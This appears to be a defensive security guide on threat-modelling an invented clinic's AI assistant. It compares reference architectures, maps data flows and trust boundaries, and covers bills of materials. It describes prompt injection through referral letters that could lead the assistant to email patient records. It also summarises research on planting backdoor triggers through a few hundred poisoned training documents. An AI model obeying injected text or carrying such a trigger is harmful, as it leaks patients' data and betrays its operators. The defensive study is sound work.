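| 1. Foundation models | The core model | Adversarial examples, model stealing, hidden triggers |
| 2. Data operations | Databases, vector stores and retrieval pipelines | Data poisoning, data tampering, model extraction |
| 3. Agent frameworks | Toolkits for building agents | Malicious code in a library, weak checks on input |
| 4. Deployment and infrastructure | The cloud or local machines that run agents | Compromised software images, stolen computing power |
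| 5. Evaluation and observability | Tools for testing and monitoring agents | Leaks through logs, falsified monitoring data |
| 6. Security and compliance | Controls that cut across the other layers | Poisoning or evasion of AI security agents |
| 7. Agent ecosystem | The applications in which agents meet users and other agents | Tool misuse, impersonation, manipulated goals |

An analyst sorts the system's components into these layers, goes through each layer's threats, and then looks for attacks that cross from one layer to another. The next steps are ranking, mitigation and monitoring.

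Layer 5 is the most useful addition for the clinic because logging software has a poor record and none of Google's twelve components covers logs. Huang lists the leak of sensitive information through logs and dashboards as a separate threat.

The boundaries between the layers are less satisfactory. Huang lists "model stealing" under foundation models and "model inversion/extraction" under data operations, and describes both as copying a model by sending it queries. The second entry also covers reconstructing the training data. Analysts could therefore file the same finding in either layer, or count it in both. Google places this attack in the application, under the name "model reverse engineering", because a team can limit the number of queries there. Each placement has a reason, but two audits with the same findings could appear to differ when compared by layer.

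Huang places tool misuse in the agent ecosystem layer, among the threats to business applications. The harm appears in that layer, but if a letter tricked the clinic's assistant into emailing a record, an engineer would most likely fix the orchestrator, which belongs to the agent frameworks layer, or narrow the permissions of the two tools.

The lists also fit some systems much better than others. Several of the thirteen threats in the agent ecosystem concern marketplaces, such as false ratings and manipulated prices, which don't matter to a clinic with one assistant. All the threats under security and compliance concern AI agents that do security work, so none of them apply to a clinic that uses ordinary passwords and permissions.

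The most serious omission is prompt injection, which does not appear by name in any of the seven layers' lists. Huang mentions it later, as a threat to conversational agents. The nearest entries are "agent goal manipulation" and "compromised RAG pipelines". An analyst who already knew about prompt injection could fit it under either, but one who relied on the lists might miss it.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *MAESTRO v2* (2026), released on 22 June 2026, replaces the seven layers with ten. They come from a companion paper, the Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Agents* (2026), which arranges them in three domains:

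- Infrastructure, intelligence and knowledge (layers 1 to 3).
- Agency, environment and execution (layers 4 to 7).
- Governance and accountability (layers 8 to 10).

The new version has cross-cutting layers for governance, safety, monitoring and identity management, so the clinic's logins and permissions should be easier to place. In September 2026, the Cloud Security Alliance still marked it as open for peer review. The Alliance's *Securing the Agentic Control Plane*, another paper on the same architecture, had finished its review by July but had not appeared in final form.

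Layer 4 of MAESTRO meant deployment and infrastructure in version 1, but in version 2 it belongs to the domain of agency, environment and execution. Anyone who files a flaw under "MAESTRO layer 4" should therefore add the version or, better, write out the layer's name.

### Assets and an older design

Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid (2025), in *Threat Modeling for AI*, divide a system by what an attacker might want to read or change. The three Intel researchers name eight types of asset:

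- Inputs, including retrieved passages, tool descriptions and the results of tool calls.
- Outputs, including requests to use a tool.
- Output details, such as confidence scores and explanations.
- Datasets for training, validation or retrieval.
- Model parameters, chiefly the weights.
- Criteria for validation or monitoring.
- Results of validation or monitoring.
- Hyperparameters, the settings that engineers choose for a model's structure, data processing and training.

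The validation criteria category is the least clear. Its five examples are identical to the five for inputs, apparently because of an editing mistake.

In the method that goes with the list, Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues start with the vulnerabilities that a team has already found. For each one, the team records which asset an attacker could affect and how strongly. The team can then look up which attacks this makes possible, and reuse the record when somebody publishes a new attack. With most other frameworks, an analyst starts with a known attack, checks whether each of its steps would succeed in the product, and then starts again with the next attack.

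"How strongly" has nine possible answers. Four describe how much an attacker can read, from the whole asset to only the fact that something uses it. Four describe how much the attacker can change, and the last concerns availability. Control over part of an asset usually gives weaker control over the whole. For example, someone who writes a tool's description can change every word of it but can only add to the prompt that contains it. Control also weakens as it passes from one asset to the next, so an attacker who can change an input can only influence the output.

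In the clinic, the sender of a referral letter controls everything in it. If the orchestrator retrieves a passage from the letter, that passage becomes part of the prompt, so the sender may influence the model's output. That output can include requests to use tools, so the sender may also influence what the message-sending tool does. Tracing this path describes the risk more precisely than saying that the assistant is vulnerable to prompt injection.

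The method also covers components that a team cannot inspect. The clinic does not know how the developer trained the downloaded model or who had access to the data. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues would have the clinic state and justify its assumptions, for instance that nobody outside the developer could alter the training set. If that assumption proved false, the clinic could work out which of its assets were affected. But a list of assets does not identify who should make a repair, because a single asset, such as the text of a prompt, may have passed through the front end, the loader, the index and the orchestrator. The clinic therefore still needs a list of components.

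*A Reference Architecture for Designing Foundation Model Based Systems* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier design that is now mainly of historical interest. Lu, Zhu and colleagues first posted it in 2023 at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. Its system layer holds the components of the running system, its operation layer holds tools for responsible AI, and its supply chain layer produces the software that goes into the system. The architecture was meant to help designers build responsible systems and does not catalogue flaws.

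Lu and colleagues' warning about boundaries is still useful. They expected large models to absorb the components around them, sometimes taking over half of one. They thought a typical system in five years would use a large model to coordinate other software, and the clinic's assistant already works much like that. If the clinic's next model could read attachments directly, the clinic might drop part of its document loader. The danger from hostile attachments would remain, and the analyst would have to look for it in the prompt and the model.

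### Layers, data flows and lifecycle stages

An analyst can divide a system by function, data flow or life-cycle stage. MAESTRO divides it into functional layers. The Berryville map follows the flow of data, as do the links that Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues draw between assets. The lower half of Google's map follows the stages of making a model, although Google also sorts its components into groups that look like layers.

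For example, suppose someone sends the clinic a forged letter. It could end up in the folder of old letters for fine-tuning, or the document loader could pass it to the index, and it might then reach a prompt the same afternoon.

A layered map puts both cases under data, which is convenient if one person at the clinic is in charge of data, because that person has to deal with the letter either way. A data-flow map shows the cases as separate paths, one leading to the weights and the other to the prompt and then to the tools. The analyst can see what the letter could affect, but not who is responsible for each part. A lifecycle map puts the first case before deployment and the second during use, which helps the clinic decide when to check for each. It can check the folder each time it fine-tunes the model, but has to check the loader's documents as they arrive.

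Layers are probably best for filing findings, and data flows for looking for attacks. Lifecycle stages mostly help to decide when to run a check and whether a supplier should run it. It is a mistake to expect one drawing to do all of this. Shostack's complaint about the Berryville risks came partly from that mistake, because Berryville drew the flows and then analysed the boxes rather than the flows.

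### The clinic's assistant on SAIF and MAESTRO

The table shows where the clinic's ten components fit on Google's main map, its extension for agents, and version 1 of MAESTRO. The placements follow the published definitions, but another analyst might reasonably place one or two components differently.

| Clinic's component | SAIF, main map | SAIF, agent extension | MAESTRO, version 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
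| Web front end | Application | Application and perception; response rendering | Agent ecosystem |
| Orchestrator | Application | Perception; orchestration | Agent frameworks |
| Language model | The model | Reasoning core | Foundation models |
| Fine-tuning data | Training data | No place | Data operations |
| Inference server | Model serving | No place | Deployment and infrastructure |
| Document loader | No clear place | Retrieved content, loosely | Data operations |
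| Retrieval index | No place | Retrieved content | Data operations |
| Patient-record interface | Agent | Tools | Agent ecosystem, by its threats |
| Message-sending tool | Agent | Tools | Agent ecosystem, by its threats |
| Logs | No place | No place; logging is a control | Evaluation and observability |

The document loader is hard to place. Despite its name, Google's "data filtering and processing" covers only the preparation of training data. The extension has an entry for retrieved content but none for the program that collects it. MAESTRO includes retrieval pipelines in data operations, so the loader fits there, but this groups it with the index and the fine-tuning letters. All three hold or handle documents, but they need different checks.

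Google warns that logs may store entire conversations, including data from tools, and recommends logging an agent's actions so that people can audit them. But it treats logging as a control rather than a component, so an analyst who goes through the components one by one won't reach it. The clinic's logs contain patients' details, so they should have their own row whichever map the clinic uses.

Tools are hard to place in MAESTRO. Huang does not say which layer contains a tool's own code, so the table puts tools in the agent ecosystem layer, where the threats he lists include tool misuse and insecure integrations. That layer also contains the front end, so a clinic that assigned one person to each layer would have the same person look after the login page and the program that opens patients' records.

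"Orchestration" also has several meanings. The clinic's orchestrator is a single program, whereas orchestration in Google's extension covers the tools, memory and retrieved content that such a program uses. Huang lists "orchestration attacks" under infrastructure, and these are attacks on systems such as Kubernetes, which manage software across many machines.

Reading the table in the other direction shows what the clinic left off its list. None of its ten components corresponds to Google's "model frameworks and code", although the PyTorch flaw was in that kind of software. The clinic had counted PyTorch as part of the inference server. The list also has no separate entry for the stored model file or the fine-tuning process, and a person with access to either could change the model before anyone used it. MAESTRO's fifth layer also raises the question of who tests the assistant after each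 change. A reference architecture is worth consulting to find such omissions, even when its categories fit the system badly.

### Criteria for choosing

The choice depends first on who built the model. A team that trains its own from scratch needs either the Berryville map's detail on data and learning or the lower half of Google's map. A team that sends prompts to a remote model can concentrate on the upper half of Google's map and write down its assumptions about the provider, as Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues recommend. A team that fine-tunes an existing model controls only the last stage of training and has to trust the earlier ones, so it should use both halves of Google's map.

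The choice also depends on whether the system acts through tools. For a model that only drafts text for a person to read, Google's main map is probably enough, with the entry for retrieved content added if the system looks things up. If the system can send messages or open records, the analyst needs Google's extension for agents or Huang's MAESTRO. MAESTRO is better when several agents work together, because it lists threats such as impersonation between agents. Much of that material is irrelevant to a system with one agent and two tools.

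The Cloud Security Alliance's ten-layer architecture has an advantage for teams that must also report their findings against a standard. The Alliance's AI Controls Matrix has 243 control objectives in 18 domains, according to Campus Technology's *Cloud Security Alliance Expands Focus on Governance and Assurance for Agentic AI* (2026). The Alliance has mapped the matrix to its architecture and to ISO 42001 (a standard for managing AI), ISO 27001 (its counterpart for information security) and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. An auditor could therefore trace a finding from a component to a control and then to a standard. Somebody still has to check that the control works. A team that bases its reports on version 2 of MAESTRO will probably have to revise them when the final text appears.

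The clinic fine-tuned its model, runs one agent and uses two tools, so Google's map with the extension is the better starting point. The clinic should add entries for the document loader and the logs, using Huang's threats for the logs. If an auditor later asks for ISO 42001, the clinic can add a column for the matching controls to its list of components.

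## Drawing the architecture of a particular system

The clinic uses Google's map, its extension for agents and the two added entries to decide which kinds of component to look for in its own system. It lists the components it finds, records their versions and origins, draws the data flows between them, marks privileges and trust boundaries, and writes down who controls each part. An analyst goes back and forth between these steps, because drawing a data flow often reveals a component that nobody had listed.

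### Listing the components

Asking the staff is the quickest way to start, but they describe the system from memory, so code, configuration files and contracts are more reliable. The code shows which libraries a program imports and which addresses it contacts. Configuration files show which model the inference server loads, which account each program runs under and where the logs go. Contracts name the outside companies that store or process data, and they may be the only evidence about a service whose code the clinic cannot see.

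*The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) sorts the parts of AI systems into artifacts, transformations and infrastructure. Artifacts are lasting objects such as weights, prompt templates and indexes. Transformations are the processes that make one artifact from others, and infrastructure is what those processes run on. An analyst who finds an artifact can then look for the transformation that produced it.

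Software builds a retrieval index in three steps. It cuts documents into passages, turns each passage into a list of numbers called an embedding, and arranges the embeddings so that a program can search them. The second step usually takes a model of its own, but the clinic's list has only one model. Someone who read the document loader's code would find the embedding model, which a library downloaded the first time somebody ran the loader. Tracing the origin of the language model's file in the same way leads to the script that fine-tuned it. The clinic can keep its list at ten entries by recording the embedding model under the document loader and the script under the language model.

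The drawing can't include most of the system's software packages because there are too many. Cesarano and Monperrus measured a typical set of 48 open-source AI projects and found that they declare 4,664 direct dependencies. Including indirect dependencies, the total was 11,508 packages and about 392 million lines of code. The clinic uses fewer projects but will still have far more packages than fit on a page, so it needs to list them separately.

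### Bills of materials

A bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the software, models and datasets that a system contains, with their versions and origins. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) traces the idea to manufacturing, where it lists a product's parts and sub-assemblies. The main security use of a bill of materials is to find out quickly whether a system contains a particular component. Early in 2026, for instance, attackers published a release of LiteLLM, a package for calling language models, that stole cloud credentials and other secrets. With an up-to-date bill, the clinic could check in minutes whether it had that release, even if other software had brought in LiteLLM as a dependency.

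The two widely adopted formats, CycloneDX from OWASP and SPDX from the Linux Foundation, both now cover AI. In CycloneDX, models are a type of component, as are software, hardware, source code and configurations, and a model's entry can name its manufacturer and licence. The format also has a type of bill for online services, which would suit a clinic that rented its model. Ecma International's *Standard ECMA-424* (2025) made version 1.7 a formal standard in December 2025, and OWASP's *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML BOM* (2026) followed in March. The CycloneDX project has announced version 2.0, which will let tools and suppliers exchange threat models, including those made with STRIDE or MAESTRO.

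SPDX has an AI profile with fields for the type of model, how the application uses it, its training methods, its limitations and its energy consumption. A separate dataset profile covers type, size, collection method, access and preparation. The clinic could use it to record where the old letters came from and whether anyone removed patients' names. *What's new in SPDX 3.1* (Bennet, 2026) lists new profiles for services, hardware, safety, operations and the supply chain. SPDX (2026) published the first release candidate of version 3.1 for testing in January, warning that features might change, and had announced no final release on its news page by 9 September. A clinic that starts now would therefore be wise to use a stable version.

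Governments have also begun to say what a bill of materials should contain. Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) describes joint guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its G7 partners on bills of materials for AI systems. The guidance is voluntary, but the law firm thinks it could help organisations meet some duties under the EU AI Act. In July, CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) updated the advice for software in general.

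*A Survey on Mapping Digital Systems with Bill of Materials* (2026) cites studies which found that bill-of-materials formats omit information needed for risk assessment, handle hidden dependencies poorly and cover AI systems incompletely. The same component can also look different in two of these formats, SPDX and CycloneDX.

Cesarano and Monperrus point to behavioural dependencies that no package manager tracks. A retrieval index depends on the embedding model that produced it. If the clinic replaced that model without rebuilding the index, searches would still run without errors but might return the wrong passages. A prompt similarly depends on the output format that the orchestrator requires. The clinic has to record these dependencies by hand.

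A bill can also list the correct file with an incorrect history. A hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents, shows whether the clinic's model file matches the one on the hub. It does not confirm the entry's description of how the developer trained the model, because nobody can repeat the training and get exactly the same weights.

### Who controls each part

The names in the bill don't by themselves identify who owns each component, so the clinic should also record who can change it, including people who have no official responsibility for it. The clinic and the entries below are invented.

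| Component | Origin | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Web front end | Open-source project | The clinic's developer |
| Orchestrator | The clinic's own code | The clinic's developer |
| Language model | Public hub, then fine-tuning | Anyone who can write to the model folder |
| Fine-tuning data | Old clinic letters | Staff with access to the folder |
| Inference server | Open-source project | An IT contractor |
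| Document loader | The clinic's own code, with an embedding model from the hub | The clinic's developer |
| Retrieval index | Open-source database | The developer and, through the loader, anyone who sends a document |
| Patient-record interface | Supplier of the records system | The supplier; an administrator sets its permissions |
| Message-sending tool | Messaging company | The company; an administrator sets its permissions |
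| Logs | Open-source project | An IT contractor |

A list of official owners would be wrong only in its entry for the retrieval index, because the developer maintains the database but strangers supply part of its contents.

The clinic should also note in the same record which account each program uses and what privileges that account has. If the orchestrator opens patient records through a single account that can read all of them, a receptionist's request can reach the same patient records as a doctor's, even if the two users have different permissions at login.

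### The clinic's data flows and trust boundaries

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) contains an exercise on an imaginary platform for hospital records. The exercise tells students to number every element of the data flow diagram and to draw a trust boundary between the agent and each tool it calls. The numbers let people refer to a flow without describing it again. The clinic draws four boundaries, and puts both tools behind the last one to keep the drawing simple:

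- The staff boundary separates the people who use or maintain the assistant from its software.
- The outside boundary separates the clinic from other organisations and the public.
- The model boundary separates the inference server from the orchestrator, because outside text can influence what the model writes.
- The tool boundary separates the orchestrator from the two tools, which can open records and contact patients.

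| No. | From | To | Data | Boundary crossed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Staff | Web front end | Logins and requests | Staff |
| 2 | Web front end | Staff | Answers | Staff |
| 3 | Web front end | Orchestrator | Request and user's identity | None |
| 4 | Orchestrator | Web front end | Answer | None |
| 5 | Outside senders | Document loader | Guidelines, letters, attachments | Outside |
| 6 | Document loader | Retrieval index | Passages | None |
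| 7 | Orchestrator | Retrieval index | Search query | None |
| 8 | Retrieval index | Orchestrator | Matching passages | None |
| 9 | Orchestrator | Inference server | Prompt | Model |
| 10 | Inference server | Orchestrator | Text, including tool calls | Model |
| 11 | Orchestrator | Patient-record interface | Request for a record | Tool |
| 12 | Patient-record interface | Orchestrator | Record | Tool |
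| 13 | Orchestrator | Message-sending tool | Recipient and text | Tool |
| 14 | Message-sending tool | Outside recipients | Text or email | Outside |
| 15 | Orchestrator | Logs | Prompts, outputs, tool calls | None |
| 16 | Logs | Staff | Entries for audits and repairs | Staff |
| 17 | Model hub | Language model | Downloaded weights | Outside |
| 18 | Staff | Fine-tuning data | Old letters | Staff |
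| 19 | Fine-tuning data | Language model | Training examples | None |
| 20 | Language model | Inference server | Weights | None |

Twelve of the twenty flows cross a boundary. Flow 19 runs directly from one data store to another, which suggests that a program is missing, because a folder of letters cannot train a model by itself. The fine-tuning script belongs between the two stores, and a download script belongs in flow 17. The diagram stops at the patient-record interface. The clinic should note on the drawing that the records database behind that interface has its own supplier and needs its own diagram.

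The ten components gave an analyst 48 STRIDE questions. Three for each flow and two for each of the four outside parties (staff, senders, recipients and the hub) bring the total to 116. The total varies slightly because some analysts also apply repudiation to data stores. That makes sense for logs, since somebody who can delete an entry can deny what it recorded.

### Eight boundaries and two

Two published models by the same analysts show how much trust boundaries can vary. *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026) describes a healthcare assistant much like the clinic's. The assistant has five main components: a web application, a platform that holds health records, an orchestrator, a language model, and outside resources such as translation services. The paper defines eight trust boundaries: User, Healthcare Platform, External Resources, Orchestrator,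 LLM Interaction, External Communication, Model Management and Data Logging.

In *From Prompt to Physical Actuation*, Nagaraja, Bahsi and da Cunha (2026) draw only two trust boundaries for a robot that takes instructions in ordinary language. One encloses the edge server, a computer that plans the robot's tasks and contains five processes and three data stores. The other encloses the robot. The user, the language model, an external camera, an outside information service and the physical surroundings are outside both boundaries. The diagram has 26 numbered data flows, which the researchers reduce to six places where data crosses between areas of different trust.

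In the robot model, a boundary surrounds parts that share a machine and an administrator, whereas several boundaries in the healthcare model mark an activity, such as logging. So although the healthcare model has four times as many boundaries, the healthcare assistant doesn't have four times as many dangerous places. Because the robot model has only two boundaries, the analyst has fewer crossings to study, and more flows stay inside one area.

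This matters because Nagaraja and Bahsi treat those internal flows as "assumed secure due to mutual trust". The assumption saves work, but trusting a program does not justify trusting the data it passes on. In the clinic, a referral letter crosses the outside boundary once, at flow 5. Its text, including any hidden instruction, then reaches the orchestrator through flows 6 and 8 without crossing another boundary. Flow 20 also crosses no boundary, yet a malicious model file could have travelled through it and used the PyTorch flaw to take over the inference server.

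The robot's edge server has the same problem. Text on a sign could pass from the camera to a program that describes the scene and then into the prompt, with the last step happening inside the boundary. Nagaraja and colleagues deal with this by tracing whole attacks from their entry point to the robot's movements. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026) likewise follows attack paths through the healthcare model and computes risk scores for them. The assumption is therefore less harmful in these studies than it would be for someone who copied only the boundaries.

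A simple remedy is to label each flow with the least trustworthy source of the data in it. Flow 8 would then have the label "includes text from outside senders", and so would flow 9, because the passages go into the prompt. An analyst would examine both flows whether or not they crossed a trust boundary.

### The trusted computing base

Security engineers use the term "trusted computing base" for the parts whose compromise would undermine the security of the whole system. Dehghantanha and Homayoun's *SoK: The Attack Surface of Agentic AI*, a 2026 survey of attacks on systems that use tools, proposes one for AI agents. It consists of:

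- the model's weights and the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions;
- the software that runs tools and limits what they can do;
- the stores of passwords and other secrets;
- the programs and databases that index an organisation's private documents.

The base does not include user input, outside content or the results of tool calls. The system cannot rely on the model's output either. The survey treats the model as an "untrusted code generator" whose output other software must validate before anything executes it.

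A component is "trusted" if the system depends on it, whether or not it deserves that trust. The clinic's weights are trusted in this sense because no other component could restore the model's intended behaviour if someone replaced them, so the clinic must protect the file. The model's output is not trusted because, even with unaltered weights, the model will produce a harmful tool call if the text in a letter leads it to. The clinic therefore needs to limit who can write to the model folder and to check every tool call at flow 10.

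The proposal is a useful starting point, but it doesn't fit the clinic exactly. The clinic's index contains both checked guidelines and unchecked letters. The index software can belong to the base, but the letters cannot, so the clinic should either keep two indexes or mark the origin of each passage. The list also omits fine-tuning data. The old letters shape the weights, so their folder and the fine-tuning script should be in the base too.

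### How finely to divide

No formal standard specifies how much detail a data flow diagram should have, and software engineers in earlier studies were confused about how much to include. The robot model uses two levels of detail, with one diagram showing the main parts and the outside parties, and a second showing the inside of the edge server. Nagaraja and Bahsi similarly divide their orchestrator into a planner that prepares prompts, an executor that calls tools, and a pipeline that stores intermediate data.

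A component is worth splitting when its parts have different privileges, different owners or input from different sources. The clinic's orchestrator is worth a second drawing because the part that assembles prompts handles text from strangers, while the part that runs tools holds the credentials for patients' records. The front end can stay whole, because dividing it into pages would add boxes with the same privileges and owner.

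Each extra process or flow adds more STRIDE questions, so a more detailed diagram takes more work to analyze. Analysts can reduce this work by treating similar elements as one. For example, a threat of eavesdropping may apply in the same way to every connection on the clinic's internal network. They should still keep flows 11 and 13 separate, because one carries the request for a patient's record and the other can send the record away.

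### When a provider hosts the model

If the clinic rented its model, the diagram would show the language model and the inference server as a single outside party. Nagaraja and colleagues draw the robot's model this way because the provider controls the weights, the training data and the machines. Their study excludes poisoned training data, which is reasonable for its purpose, but anyone who relies on the provider still has to decide whether to accept that risk.

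Flows 17 and 20 would disappear from the clinic's diagram. Flows 9 and 10 would now cross the outside boundary, and the prompts in flow 9 would carry patients' details to another company. If the clinic still wanted a fine-tuned model, it would have to send that company the old letters too.

Hosting can also create a path that bypasses the clinic's own software. Some providers let the model call tools on the provider's side, for instance to look something up, while it prepares an answer. In the robot model, these flows run between two outside parties, the model and the information service. Hostile text from the service can therefore bypass any check the edge server applies when it fetches outside data, and still influence the plan that the server receives. The clinic would need to find out whether its provider offers such tools and whether they are on.

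RAND's *How AI Architecture Shapes Security Risk* lists six areas where high-risk AI systems fail: data and retrieval, tools, orchestration, access and identity, the hosting environment, and the handling of outputs. The hosting problems it describes include self-hosted models without strong isolation and badly configured containers (packages that hold a program and everything it needs to run). A provider hosting the model would handle most of the security of the model's hosting environment, but the orchestrator and other programs would still run on the clinic's machines.

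The other five areas would remain largely the clinic's responsibility. RAND says most real failures begin in orchestration and glue code, although it gives no figures. If so, renting the model would simplify the diagram much more than it would reduce the risk.

### Evidence that diagrams help

In *How Dataflow Diagrams Impact Software Security Analysis*, Schneider, Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues (2024) tested how diagrams affected security analysis by 24 master's students. Each student analysed two similar Java applications, a week apart, one with a data flow diagram and one without. For both, they had the source code and a short description. The diagrams were of a kind that a tool can extract from code, and included notes on security features and links to the relevant lines of code. The students answered six questions, such as which services a component connects to and whether those connections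 use encryption.

Participants scored 41% higher with the diagram, averaging 6.75 out of 9 compared with 4.79 without it, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.0025). They took about the same time, 35 minutes with the diagram and 34 without. The largest gain was on the question that asked them to list a service's outgoing connections, where the average doubled from 0.875 to 1.75 out of 2. This was the only question on which the gain was significant by itself.

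The students also had to cite the code that supported each answer, and the diagram did not help them do this. They averaged 2.71 points with the diagram and 3.08 without, a gap that could easily be chance. Students who used the links to the code for most questions scored about four times as high on this measure as those who rarely did, but they chose to use the links, so they may have been the more careful students.

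The experiment is good evidence that an accurate diagram helps beginners find facts about an unfamiliar system. It is weaker evidence about finding vulnerabilities, because the diagram already contained most of the answers and the students didn't have to identify any attacks. The clinic also has to draw its own diagram, which the students didn't have to do.

*Introducing the Cyber-Physical Data Flow Diagram to Improve Threat Modelling* (2026) comes closer to the clinic's task. It compared a plain data flow diagram with one extended for physical devices, and the group with the extended version found significantly more attack scenarios. The effect was large, but the sample was small, and both groups had a diagram, so the experiment did not test whether having one helps. The result suggests that details specific to a type of system are worth adding, though nobody in the experiment analysed a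 system like the clinic's, and practitioners may behave differently from students. *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* (Mbaka and Tuma, 2024) is a registered plan to test whether diagrams help practitioners judge threats that someone has already identified.

*A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique* (Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, 2015) reports the best figures on what analysts miss. Over three years, 57 master's students applied STRIDE to a system for publishing newspapers online. In the first two years, 41 students in ten teams analysed a version with no security features. In the third year, the other 16 students, in four teams, analysed a version with logins and access controls. Experts compared the threats each team found with the threats in a published catalogue that applied to the system.

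| Measure (average per team) | First two years | Third year |
|---|---|---|
| Elements in the diagram | 14.3 | 47.25 |
| Hours spent | 25.1 | 73.75 |
| Correct threats found per hour, excluding time spent documenting them | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| Share of reported threats that were correct | 81% | 76% |
| Share of applicable threats that the team found | 36% | 31% |

The teams in the first two years had drawn correct diagrams but still missed nearly two thirds of the applicable threats. They overlooked denial-of-service threats most often, missing almost three times as many as they found. They reported about as many wrong repudiation threats as right ones. Teams that spent longer did not find more threats, and the students didn't seem to realise how many they had missed.

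These percentages measure coverage of a catalogue, and some of the missed entries may have been unimportant. One team of five found 53 threats and missed two, so the method can work much better than it did on average. The study had no group working without STRIDE, so it cannot show whether the method was better than careful thought. Productivity was lower in the third year, perhaps because the diagrams were larger, but the difference was not statistically significant and the system had also changed.

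The clinic's diagram has 34 elements, counting components, flows and outside parties, which puts it between the two averages. The clinic should expect a first analysis to miss a great deal. It might ask two people to work separately and then compare their lists. It might also spend extra time on ways of overloading the assistant, such as very long prompts or attachments.

### Parts left out, old diagrams and hosted services

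Nobody asks the STRIDE questions about a component that is missing from the diagram. People are most likely to leave out things they don't think of as part of the running system, such as the clinic's embedding model and its fine-tuning script. Missing security features are even harder to draw. Schneider and colleagues consider this the hardest open problem with data flow diagrams, because an unmarked arrow may mean that a check is absent or that nobody looked for one. The clinic can write "no check" beside flow 10 if it has confirmed that nothing validates the model's tool calls, and "unknown" if it hasn't.

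Diagrams also go out of date. *AIBoMGen* (2026) reports that keeping bills of materials current is a common difficulty and that the manual work discourages people from using them. Hand-drawn diagrams probably have the same problems. The clinic can generate much of its bill of materials automatically whenever it installs software, but it has to review the diagram when someone adds a tool, changes a permission or connects a new source of documents. A date and a named person on the diagram help readers judge whether to trust it.

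A hosted model can change without any action by the clinic. Cesarano and Monperrus cite a benchmark on which GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% in three months. A diagram of the system would not have shown the change. If the clinic moved to a hosted model, it should ask the provider whether it can stay on one version and how much notice it would get of a change. It could also run the same set of test requests every week, including a letter with a harmless hidden instruction, and investigate any change in the answers.

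## Examining the data, training and model components

Seven kinds of component are in place before a user enters any input: data sources, filters, stored training data, framework code, model files, weights and the inference server. A problem in one can pass into the next, so it makes sense to examine them in that order and identify what each one accepts without verification.

| Component | What it takes on trust | Typical weakness | Test |
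|---|---|---|---|
| Data sources | Outside pages and documents | An outsider adds or changes text | Download a sample again and compare it with the stored copy |
| Filters | Text that looks well written | False or hostile text gets through | Insert marked test documents and count how many come out |
| Stored training data | Everyone with write access | Changes that nobody recorded | Compare the files' hashes with a signed list |
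| Framework code | Packages from public repositories | Known flaws and malicious packages | Compare installed versions with published advisories |
| Model file | Whoever wrote the file | Loading the file runs code | Check the format, then load the file on an isolated machine |
| Weights | The training process and everyone who has stored the file | Hidden behaviour | Check the file's hash and test the model's answers |
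| Inference server | The model file and the programs that send prompts | Remote control or overload | Check the version and try to reach the server from other machines |

### Data sources and filters

Some public datasets are lists of web addresses, and each team downloads the contents itself. If a listed website's domain registration lapses, an attacker can buy the domain and serve different contents to the next team. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of attacks, repeats an estimate that someone could poison 0.01% of LAION-400M, a large public dataset, in roughly this way for about $60. A publisher can list a hash of the contents beside each address so that teams can detect changes, but this check also rejects pages that changed for harmless reasons.

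An attacker can also add text to websites that belong to other people. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a comment planted on a web page would end up in a training set. They looked for comment sections on 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and found them on 3.4%. They then replaced real comments with planted ones in their own copies of the pages and ran these through the software that prepares training data. The estimate multiplies three probabilities:

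P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(comment survives text extraction) × P(page survives filtering) = 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

About 0.13% of attempts would succeed. Most fail at the first step or in the filters, which apply general rules, then a language check, then a quality score. These filters remove low-quality pages but don't screen for hostile ones. Pages with planted comments and pages with their original comments survived at similar rates (5.5% and 7.2%, respectively), and Graf and colleagues did not consider the difference significant. Attacks through advertisements failed because the advertisement text never reached the extracted copy.

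The same method can test any filter. The analyst writes harmless documents that the filter should reject, marks them so they are easy to remove, and runs them through it. The analyst might then report that eight of ten test letters with impossible dosages passed every filter.

### How many poisoned documents are enough

Researchers used to assume that to poison a model, an attacker needed to control a fixed share of its training data, such as 0.1%. For a large model, that would be an impractical amount of text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*.

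They planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is in the input. In their main experiment, the trigger made the model write gibberish. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). They usually used about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, so the largest model had over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They also trained versions of the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the data and ran each combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

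The attack's effect was measured as the increase in the output's perplexity when the trigger was present. Perplexity is high when text is hard to predict, as gibberish is, and an increase of more than 50 meant that the text was noticeably worse. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 in models of every size, but the attack did not work with 100. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up about 420,000 of the 260 billion training tokens, or 0.00016%.

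Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. The result depended on the number of poisoned examples, and increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. A team therefore can't rely on a large collection of clean documents to dilute a few poisoned ones.

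The study has important limits. Writing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and the largest model was small by commercial standards. The study also did not test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean data gradually weakened the backdoor.

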